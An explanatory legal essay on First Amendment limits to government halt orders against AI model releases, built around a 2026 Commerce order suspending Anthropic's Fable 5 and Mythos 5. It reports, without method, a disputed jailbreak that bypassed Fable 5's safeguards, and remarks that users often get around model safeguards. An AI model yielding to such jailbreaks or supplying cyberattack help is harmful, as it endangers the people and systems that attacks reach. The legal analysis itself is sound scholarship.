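# First Amendment obstacles to government orders halting the release of AI models or weights

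## What a halt order is, and the questions a court would ask

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts have applied it to books, films, video games and, in a few cases, computer code, but they have not settled whether it also protects the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The question was hypothetical until June 2026, when the government first tried to stop a release by issuing a halt order. A halt order forbids a developer to release a model or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or requires the developer to withdraw a model already released.

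### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are versions of one underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 was for a restricted group and had some of those safeguards lifted. From then on, Anthropic needed a government licence to let any foreign national use either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

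The ban covered everyone who was neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident, both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company therefore shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item or transaction. Commerce can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter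 was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which Commerce enforces under that act. It lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This second provision is an odd basis for an order that also cut off Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but finds no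 precedent for a worldwide licence requirement built on it. Six days after the order, a group of lawmakers sent Commerce a letter asking it to identify every authority it relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The reason came out indirectly, through David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", meaning a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In this version, which Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the jailbreak gave access to something close to a cyber weapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the jailbreak as narrow and said the demonstration had found a few minor software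 flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

This factual dispute would matter in court because a government that restricts speech has to show that the harm it fears is real. The suspicion that Commerce was punishing a company the administration disliked would also matter. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a "supply chain risk". A California judge called that designation unlawful retaliation in August 2026 (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but a divided appeals court panel later sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

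Lutnick lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for users on a list of approved organisations; Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him citing "significant progress" in talks with the company. He kept Fable 5 under restriction and reserved the right to adjust the requirements again if circumstances changed, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, and access returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said publicly that the government had used the interval to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic made four commitments to the government, listed by GovCon Wire, including one on access to models for evaluation before release.

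A halt can also happen without an order. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer announced it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Because the developer agreed, a court would have much less to review.

### Publishing weights and offering access

Both halted models were hosted. A hosted model stays on its developer's servers. Users send it prompts over the internet and receive answers but never hold the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine), and enough computing power needs nothing more from the developer to run the model.

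An order against publishing weights differs from an order against access because publication is a single act that nobody can undo. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer can't recall them or restore a safeguard that a user has stripped out. A government that wants to keep weights from spreading therefore has to act before they go online, which is when courts are most skeptical of restrictions on speech. The developer can argue that releasing weights is like publishing source code (a program in a language that people write and read), which the appeals court panel in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) treated as speech.

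A hosted model is more like a continuing service. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours and back on within three weeks. The developer can also block particular users or kinds of request, so a court can reasonably ask why the government didn't settle for those narrower limits. But the developer publishes no weights, so a free-speech challenge has to rest on the model's answers and on the people who want to read them.

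Export law draws a similar line, and a court would probably start there, because federal judges avoid constitutional questions when a statute can settle the case. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Handing over weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself", fits this rule well, but answering a prompt does not. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sees none of the weights, architecture or source code, and that Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

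Commerce could reply that access eventually gives rivals the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that distillation looks like the laborious process of recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form into which source code is translated so that a computer can run it. Engineers can do this slowly and imperfectly, but the rule on releases inside the United States still does not treat sharing object code as a release.

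Past practice also counts against the order. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Mayer Brown points out that companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have it.

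The government's better argument is that the regulations cover the models' outputs. They define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers an answer that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, not a class of answers. To defend that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The order's statutory basis was therefore weak where it applied to ordinary users. Congress could fix that by passing the bill, and courts would then find the constitutional question much harder to avoid.

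### The questions, in order

A court that got as far as the First Amendment would have four things to decide.

1. **Is anything the order restrains speech?** The candidates are the weights and the answers a running model produces. If neither is speech, the First Amendment drops out, and under the Constitution's ordinary test the government needs little more than a rational reason.
2. **Whose speech is it?** It might belong to the developer, to the user who wrote the prompt, or to nobody. Even in the last case a challenger could turn to listeners' rights, the First Amendment right to receive information and ideas, whoever or whatever produced them.
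3. **Does the order target content or function?** A government may be trying to stop people from learning something, or it may be trying to stop a machine from doing something.
4. **Does the order act before publication?** If so it may be a prior restraint: a measure that forbids speech, or requires permission for it, before it happens, as opposed to punishing it afterwards. Courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech.

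The June order's focus on foreigners complicates the question of whose speech is at stake. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens abroad have no First Amendment rights. That holding would help the government against foreign readers abroad, but much less against Anthropic, an American company, or the American customers who also lost access.

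Whether an order targets content or function usually decides which test it has to pass. Most limits based on what speech says face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that it chose the least restrictive means of serving it. Few limits survive this test. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a town's sign code that treated signs giving directions to an event more harshly than political signs. Strict scrutiny applied even though the town had no particular hostility to anyone's message, because an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied.

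Intermediate scrutiny applies to rules that burden speech without targeting its content. Governments often win under this test, which comes largely from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), where the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The rule must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden much more speech than necessary. It does not have to be the least restrictive rule available, as the Court made clear in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) when it let New York City control the volume at a concert bandshell.

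It is hard to say whether an order like the one against Fable 5 regulates a tool or regulates speech. The government would say that it was regulating a tool that finds and exploits software flaws, and that it wasn't concerned with anyone's ideas. A challenger would answer that the tool works by producing text, and that the danger comes from what a reader can learn from the text. Both descriptions are accurate, and Lutnick's silence about his reasons wouldn't have helped a court choose between them.

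### Two exemptions already in the law

Export and sanctions law already contains some protection for speech. A developer would probably invoke it before the Constitution.

One exemption, at 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, takes published software and technology outside the export regulations. Software counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for instance by posting it on an open website. (Some encryption software stays under control unless its publisher meets extra conditions.) A developer whose weights are already online for anyone to copy has a strong claim to this exemption. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a plausible way out for Anthropic too, because it covers widely disseminated software. That seems generous, since the many people who used Fable 5 never received a copy of it. The exemption is also less help to a developer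 who gets an order before posting its weights.

The other is the Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3). Congress added it in 1988 to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. It bars the president from using that act to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings. The Treasury Department, which runs the sanctions, applies the amendment only to materials that already exist. Published weights might qualify, but a chatbot's answer is harder to fit in because it does not exist until somebody asks for it. A plainer difficulty is that the amendment limits only the emergency-powers act, while Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause.

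Both exemptions therefore fit an open-weight model much better than a hosted one. Because they are ordinary law, Congress can repeal them, and Commerce can rewrite § 734.7.

The only general attempt to control weights was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list and exempted open weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a year later, the list had no entry for model weights that he could cite.

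### The customer's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and the order covered them solely because of their nationality. On 23 June, Legion filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in the federal district court in Washington. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to throw out the order.

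Legion's main claims were statutory. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers act and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. It also sought a preliminary injunction to suspend the order during the case. Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Security*, also mention "constitutional concerns" in the suit but don't specify them. In the published accounts, the argument closest to a free-speech claim is Legion's statutory argument that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials, which the Berman Amendment protects. As a customer, Legion would have been an awkward plaintiff for a claim about the developer's own speech, and a claim based on listeners' rights would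 have suited it better.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, quotes one of its lawyers as saying the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left open that question and whether remote access to a model is an export at all.

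## Are model weights speech?

Courts have not yet decided whether model weights are speech, so both sides argue from older cases about ordinary computer code. The most cited is a 1990s dispute over encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it.

### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper and in source code, and later in English instructions for programming a computer to run it. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a licence to "export" any of the three. (It later dropped this requirement for the paper.) He sued in February 1995.

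Snuffle's code filled fewer than four printed pages, and it could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function. Bernstein wrote it partly as political criticism of the export rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions. Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into encryption.

District judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein. She found no meaningful difference between a programming language and "German or French", in a passage published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 1996), a digital-rights group that represented him. She applied the same reasoning to object code. Patel held that the State Department's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and when President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, she held the same of Commerce's rules.

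In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the district judge by two votes to one, but on narrower grounds. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The government said it was regulating only what the code did. Fletcher answered that source code can't run a computer directly and that people write it partly for other people to read. She added that if any functional element removed First Amendment protection, the government could censor whatever a computer might one day act on, including spoken commands.

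Fletcher was careful about how far this went. She took no position on object code and said that much software surely isn't expressive.

She then held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint without the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires when speech needs a licence. Officials decided each application by asking whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, a standard loose enough to justify almost any decision. They had 90 days, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher also rejected the argument that a rule reaching only exports does not burden American speakers, reasoning that the right at stake belongs to the speaker, not the foreign audience. The government might raise that argument to defend an order like the one of June 2026.

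The majority was less united than the vote suggests, because Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but accepted that code gets no protection for its function of controlling computers. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, thought source code was a building tool that very few people want to discuss rather than use. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

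On 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing the opinion, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000. Both sides advised sending the case back to Patel, according to EFF (2000), and the appeals court did so in April.

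Bernstein went on suing over the new rules for three more years, although Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled. According to Bernstein's press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), a government lawyer promised at a hearing in October 2002 not to enforce several parts of the rules, and Patel then dismissed the case without deciding whether they were constitutional. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, records a judgment for the government in July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury to sue over. These last two accounts are compatible, since in both Bernstein lost because he no longer faced a threat of enforcement.

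*Bernstein* therefore does not bind any court, including those in California, where Anthropic is based. Judges may still follow its reasoning if they find it persuasive, and several have done so.

### Code as speech that the government can still restrict

Two more appeals courts soon considered the question. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause reviews both rulings at length and finds that they support the slogan "code is speech" less than people usually assume.

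In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show students how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas about programming, much as musicians use a score that most people can't read. That possibility was enough for the court, although Fletcher had relied on evidence of actual use. But the court also held that the code's function mattered when reviewing the export rules, which would have to pass only intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether they did.

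In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley for posting online the source code and object code of a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. They relied on a copyright statute that bans trafficking in such tools. According to the Second Circuit, a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, messages to the program's user sometimes are, and code passed to another programmer is speech, whether it is source code or object code. Digital Law Online quotes the court's example of a novel written entirely in the ones and zeros of object code, which the court considered as much a novel as any other.

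Corley still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, found that the statute targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs and not anything it expressed, and left in place an order forbidding him to post it. This precedent is discouraging for developers of open-weight models because a court could still uphold a halt order aimed at what the weights enable a computer to do, even if it agreed that weights were speech.

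### Files for printing guns

The most recent appellate ruling is worse for developers. On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled unanimously for New Jersey against Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. The company had first fought the State Department, which settled. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop publishing the files for the state's residents, and the legislature made it a crime to give anyone there, other than a licensed manufacturer, code that could program a printer to make a gun. The company sued, which led to a long dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

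Krause held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever invokes it has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside. To decide which kind it has before it, a court looks at:

- the technical nature of the code, including whether it is source or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
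- the purpose it serves
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music because a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can do things that express nothing. She also rejected the company's broader claim that its files were speech just because they contained information. She compared code to aeronautical charts, which are full of information but have been treated by courts as products, more like a compass than a book.

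The company lost because its complaint was too vague, listing file types without explaining what the files did or what ideas they conveyed. The company also turned down a chance to add detail. So the ruling doesn't establish that gun files are unprotected, and a developer with better evidence could still win. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interprets the ruling as improving technology companies' chances. That may be right for a company whose engineers publish readable source code, but a company that publishes weights would have to prove that a file that looks much more like object code is expressive.

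The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to hear it, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about whether communicative code is covered "without more". Their argument has some merit, because *Junger* protects source code for what programmers can do with it, while Krause's test requires the publisher to show what somebody actually does or means to do with it.

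### The case against protecting weights

In April 2024, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, applied the older code cases to weights. A public comment led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had warned the government that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment, and he thought it misread *Bernstein*. Judge Fletcher's opinion in that case protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to one another. But a weights file is a list of billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing by reading it. Its main use is to let a computer turn prompts into answers.

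Rozenshtein argues that weights don't become speech just because researchers learn from them by running and dissecting them. The argument comes from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* in 2000. Kerr's example is a new padlock, whose designer can best explain how it works by letting someone take it apart. The padlock is excellent at conveying ideas about itself, but so is every object and every act, including robbing a bank to show how bank robbery is done. If teaching people about itself were enough to make a thing speech, the First Amendment would cover everything. Krause adopted this argument in 2026, which gives it more weight than it had when Rozenshtein used it.

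In Bernstein, Judge Fletcher was impressed that cryptographers could compile and test a colleague's code, but that is much like taking a padlock apart to see how it works. Snuffle, the encryption program in the case, differed from a padlock because a reader could also follow the idea in its source code. A developer would have to show that weights convey something comparable, such as a finding that one research group passes to another by publishing an altered model. An academic lab could conceivably show this. It is harder to imagine for a commercial release whose users mostly want a working assistant.

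*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Lawfare, 2024), by Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defends California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties, or to take precautions against its misuse. Since a developer can't enforce precautions on published weights, the bill would have blocked some open-weight releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

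Their article also argues that no human being writes the weights, because an automated training process produces them. They also invoke a Supreme Court test for conduct that communicates, which requires an intent to convey a particular message and an audience likely to understand it. This second argument is shaky, because the Court said in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) that protection does not depend on a narrow, clearly stated message, or it would never reach the paintings of Jackson Pollock. The authorship argument is harder to answer, because Pollock's paintings had a human author.

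All three authors accept that the First Amendment has some role. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, and that SB 1047 itself might have failed if officials had rejected every safety certificate unread or set standards that no developer could meet. In his own article Rozenshtein concedes two further exceptions:

- Restricting weights may violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game by calling it object code. He thinks this seldom matters for weights, since most people use models that run on a company's servers.
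- A developer may publish weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

The first exception is broader than Rozenshtein acknowledges. Some people need the weights themselves to run a model privately or change how it behaves, and a hosted model is a poor substitute.

### The case for protecting weights

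Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, makes the fullest argument on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He thinks the code cases are the wrong place to start. An AI system contains algorithms, which are instructions, and weights, which are the data the algorithms work on. In a large language model (a model trained mainly on text), the weights are a statistical representation of an enormous body of human speech. Developers choose what that speech includes and how much each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ starkly from one trained only on MSNBC's.

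Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) for the legal value of those choices. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court majority sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, but explained that a company engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's speech, even if it uses algorithms. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a curated model differently, and concludes that laws restricting the creation or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

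He also has a good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights. People can't read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either. Almost all modern speech is stored or sent in a form that people can't understand until a machine decodes it, and courts have never denied it protection for that reason. So the fact that weights are unreadable gives little support to Rozenshtein's case by itself.

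But decoding a disc returns the recorded song, and decoding the novel in the *Corley* example returns the novel. Running a model produces new text in response to a prompt rather than returning its training data, and often neither the developer nor any author in that data wrote the text. Paradis admits that models abstract their data far more than ordinary compression does, but says it's unclear why this should matter legally. It matters because his argument depends on the weights inheriting the original speech's protection, and the model's output is no longer that speech.

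The comparison with *Moody* has a similar gap. A social media feed shows its readers the posts that the company selected, but someone who downloads a weights file sees none of the texts that the developer selected for training. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned in a separate opinion whether a company still makes an expressive choice when it hands moderation over to an AI tool, and the same doubt applies to training. Developers now also train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks such as fixing a bug. The skills learned that way probably include the hacking skills that worried the government in June, and they are hard to describe as an edited collection of anybody's speech.

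The curation argument is much stronger against an order that blocks a model because of the political slant of its training data. Such an order would punish an editorial choice, and Rozenshtein and his co-authors would presumably object to it as well. Paradis points to China, where regulators review training data to make sure that models express the right ideas. An American halt order based on hacking ability would not punish an editorial choice, unless the stated reason is a pretext. Some critics suspected the government's motives in June 2026. EFF's *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) called the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

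### One model, four releases

Suppose a company trains a language model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It plans to release four things: a research paper about the model, the source code used to train it, the weights, and access to the model as a hosted service. The government orders a halt to all four. The table applies each position to each of them. Some entries are inferences, because none of these judges or scholars considered exactly this case.

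| | *Bernstein* panel (1999) | Third Circuit (2026) | Rozenshtein and co-authors | Paradis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research paper** | Speech | Speech | Speech | Speech |
| **Training source code** | Speech if researchers use it to exchange ideas | Covered if the company shows expressive use | Speech when it communicates ideas between people | Mostly instructions; intermediate scrutiny |
| **Weights file** | Undecided; closest to object code | Not covered unless the company shows expressive use | Not speech, with rare exceptions | Pure speech; strict scrutiny |
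| **Hosted model** | Not addressed | Depends on who is communicating what to whom | A tool, with some protection for its users | Weights are speech, but the government may regulate some of what the system does |

This disagreement doesn't affect the paper's protection, even though a rival might learn more from the paper than from the weights. Oddly, Paradis's view gives less protection to the training code, which engineers write and read, than to the weights, a file of numbers that nobody can write or read. That is the reverse of the approach in *Bernstein*, and it would also be awkward for regulators. They could more easily restrict the code for running a model, which many engineers could rewrite, than the weights, which very few organisations could afford to train again.

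Krause's test favours the government on the weights file. The file mainly instructs a machine, and the company would need specific evidence that people use it to communicate with one another. A university lab would have a better case if it published the same weights alongside the paper so that other researchers could check a claim about how the model represents software flaws. Because the test is based on use, it could treat two identical files differently, which is an uncomfortable result.

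The hosted model fits the code cases worst, because any claim to protection has to rest mainly on its answers.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. *Bernstein* offers a practical reason to follow this recommendation, because Judge Fletcher found the way officials granted licences enough to strike down the encryption rules, without deciding whether the rules were aimed at content or function.

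## Are a model's outputs speech, and whose?

If the government orders a hosted model shut down, its users lose the model's answers and the use of a tool, but not the weights. Their First Amendment case, and most of the developer's, depends on whether the answers are speech and whether anyone has a right to give or receive them.

Whether outputs are protected speech also affects how cautious the government can be. An official has to read an answer to tell whether it helps someone make a weapon, so a rule against dangerous outputs is based on content. If outputs are fully protected speech, such a rule faces strict scrutiny. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) thinks some very narrow rules might pass, such as one against instructions for making the nerve agent VX. But users regularly get around a model's safeguards, so if a model explains how to make tear gas, someone could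 probably get more dangerous instructions from it. Regulators may therefore want to act on the tear gas answer too, but Salib doubts that a rule with such a margin of safety would survive strict scrutiny.

### The company, the reader and the writer

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson make the best-known argument for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They ask whether the First Amendment covers what generative AI produces and are "inclined to say yes". They accept that a model has no rights of its own, but consider whether an order against its outputs might violate the rights of the company that built it, the people who read its answers or the people who use it to write.

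The company chooses what to train the model on and which answers to reward. Volokh and colleagues compare it to a publisher who founds a newspaper, hires reporters and leaves the writing to them. The Supreme Court held in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) and again in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that corporations have speech rights. But Volokh and colleagues acknowledge that the newspaper comparison may extend protection too far, since a company also influences what it says through hiring and budgeting, and the First Amendment can't protect all of those decisions. Models also produce text that nobody at the company wrote, saw or expected. The legal scholar Dan Burk likens such text to patterns in clouds, which people find meaningful although nobody intended them to be. Volokh and colleagues think this comparison understates the company's role, because developers design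 models to produce text that people understand. They leave open whether the outputs are the company's speech because they think readers' First Amendment rights may be enough to protect them.

The best precedent for readers' rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a federal law, the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it violated the rights of the American addressee, without asking whether the foreign government that sent the material had any. In a 1976 case about drug prices, the Court also protected advertising, partly for the sake of consumers. Several courts have said that dead people have no constitutional rights, yet nobody thinks the government could ban Aristotle's works. Volokh and colleagues conclude that a state couldn't forbid AI systems to criticise the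 government or discuss abortion, whether or not anyone is speaking.

People also use these models to draft text, fill gaps and do research. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public, because a recording supplies material for later speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to ban the use of a camera, even though the camera isn't a speaker. Volokh and colleagues put AI models in the same class as cameras and the printing press.

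They admit that output built into personalised advertising might get only the weaker protection given to advertisements, and that the government might be able to require some disclosures. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, adds that existing exceptions to free speech, such as defamation, still apply. All this fits a law against particular topics better than a halt order, which stops a model from answering on any topic.

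### Salib's case that nobody is speaking

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the idea that protected speech needs a speaker who has rights and is trying to communicate. The video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border guard in a totalitarian state, meets this test because its designer built it to convey a view of such states. AI developers instead try to build systems that can produce almost any statement. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which its engineers probably know nothing. Models also produce opinions that their developers reject, and the developers don't regard this as a malfunction. Salib considers it a coincidence when an answer matches what a developer thinks.

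Developers would struggle to change this even if they wanted to, because training can give a model broad values or a style but doesn't settle what it says about each subject. Salib compares training to raising a child. A mother who has taught her child to be kind isn't speaking when the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", and she may dislike Aunt Jennifer herself.

Users don't speak through the answers either, on this view, because they are asking for something they don't already have. Salib imagines that Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty's poem wrongly includes cream in the dish. The mistake is Betty's, and it would be the model's if Amber had asked ChatGPT. Amber does speak if she then recites the poem in public, as does a user who posts a slogan that a model suggested. But Salib thinks the government can limit what models produce without stopping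 anybody from repeating outputs that already exist.

The model has no First Amendment claim of its own under current law. Being able to express ideas is not enough to confer First Amendment rights. Foreign citizens outside the United States don't have them, and in 1983 a federal appeals court said that a talking cat didn't either.

Salib then argues that a corporation can assert speech rights only because people speak through it, so if no person is speaking, the corporation has no right to assert. This is a serious problem for the newspaper comparison, because a publisher can invoke its reporters' own speech rights, but nobody at an AI company has the reporter's role when a chatbot answers a question.

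### Listening and loudspeakers

Salib thinks the First Amendment still applies to rules about outputs, but that courts should treat them like rules about listening or about equipment people use to speak. The government can defend both kinds of rule more easily than a direct restriction on speech.

Salib's main case on the right to listen is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American academics had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, and the government refused to let him into the country. The Supreme Court accepted that the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but upheld the refusal because the government had given a legitimate and honest reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court let California stop journalists from choosing which prisoners to interview in person. Salib infers that when the speaker has no right to speak, the government needs only a good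 reason to override the audience's right to listen.

The comparison with equipment leads to intermediate scrutiny, as in the case about New York's control of concert volume. Salib relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld limits on where cinemas could show adult films. Officials had to know what a film showed to apply the rule, but the city's purpose was to prevent crime nearby. The purpose of a rule against outputs that help with cyberattacks would similarly be to prevent the attacks, not to target anyone's ideas. The rule would also have to leave people ample other ways to communicate. Salib thinks this requirement is easy to meet, because people would still have word processors, social media and the AI systems themselves for everything that doesn't threaten lives.

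But a halt order blocks a model's harmless answers along with the dangerous ones. Salib's own proposals include keeping a sufficiently dangerous model off the market. To defend such an order, the government would have to point to other models or tools as alternatives, because users couldn't use the halted model even for harmless purposes.

Even on Salib's account, some restrictions would fail, such as a wildly overbroad law with an unimportant aim. He thinks regulators should target material help with especially dangerous compounds, not chemistry in general, and that rules against false outputs should apply to factual claims, not opinions. The government's reason must also be genuine. Salib is unsure about rules that single out a viewpoint, including a racist one. *Mandel* upheld a law aimed at communists, but he allows that immigration and national security may explain that part of the result.

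The settings of *Mandel* and *Pell*, immigration and prisons, may explain more of their outcomes than Salib allows. Courts give the government unusual freedom to decide who enters the country, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reads *Mandel* as a case about that power. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Supreme Court blocked the deportation of a foreign-born union leader and treated his words as protected speech. But the union leader already lived in the United States, and immigration law treats residents better than people asking to come in, so comparing *Bridges* with *Mandel* doesn't isolate the difference between speaking and listening. Judges also defer to officials in prison cases like *Pell*.

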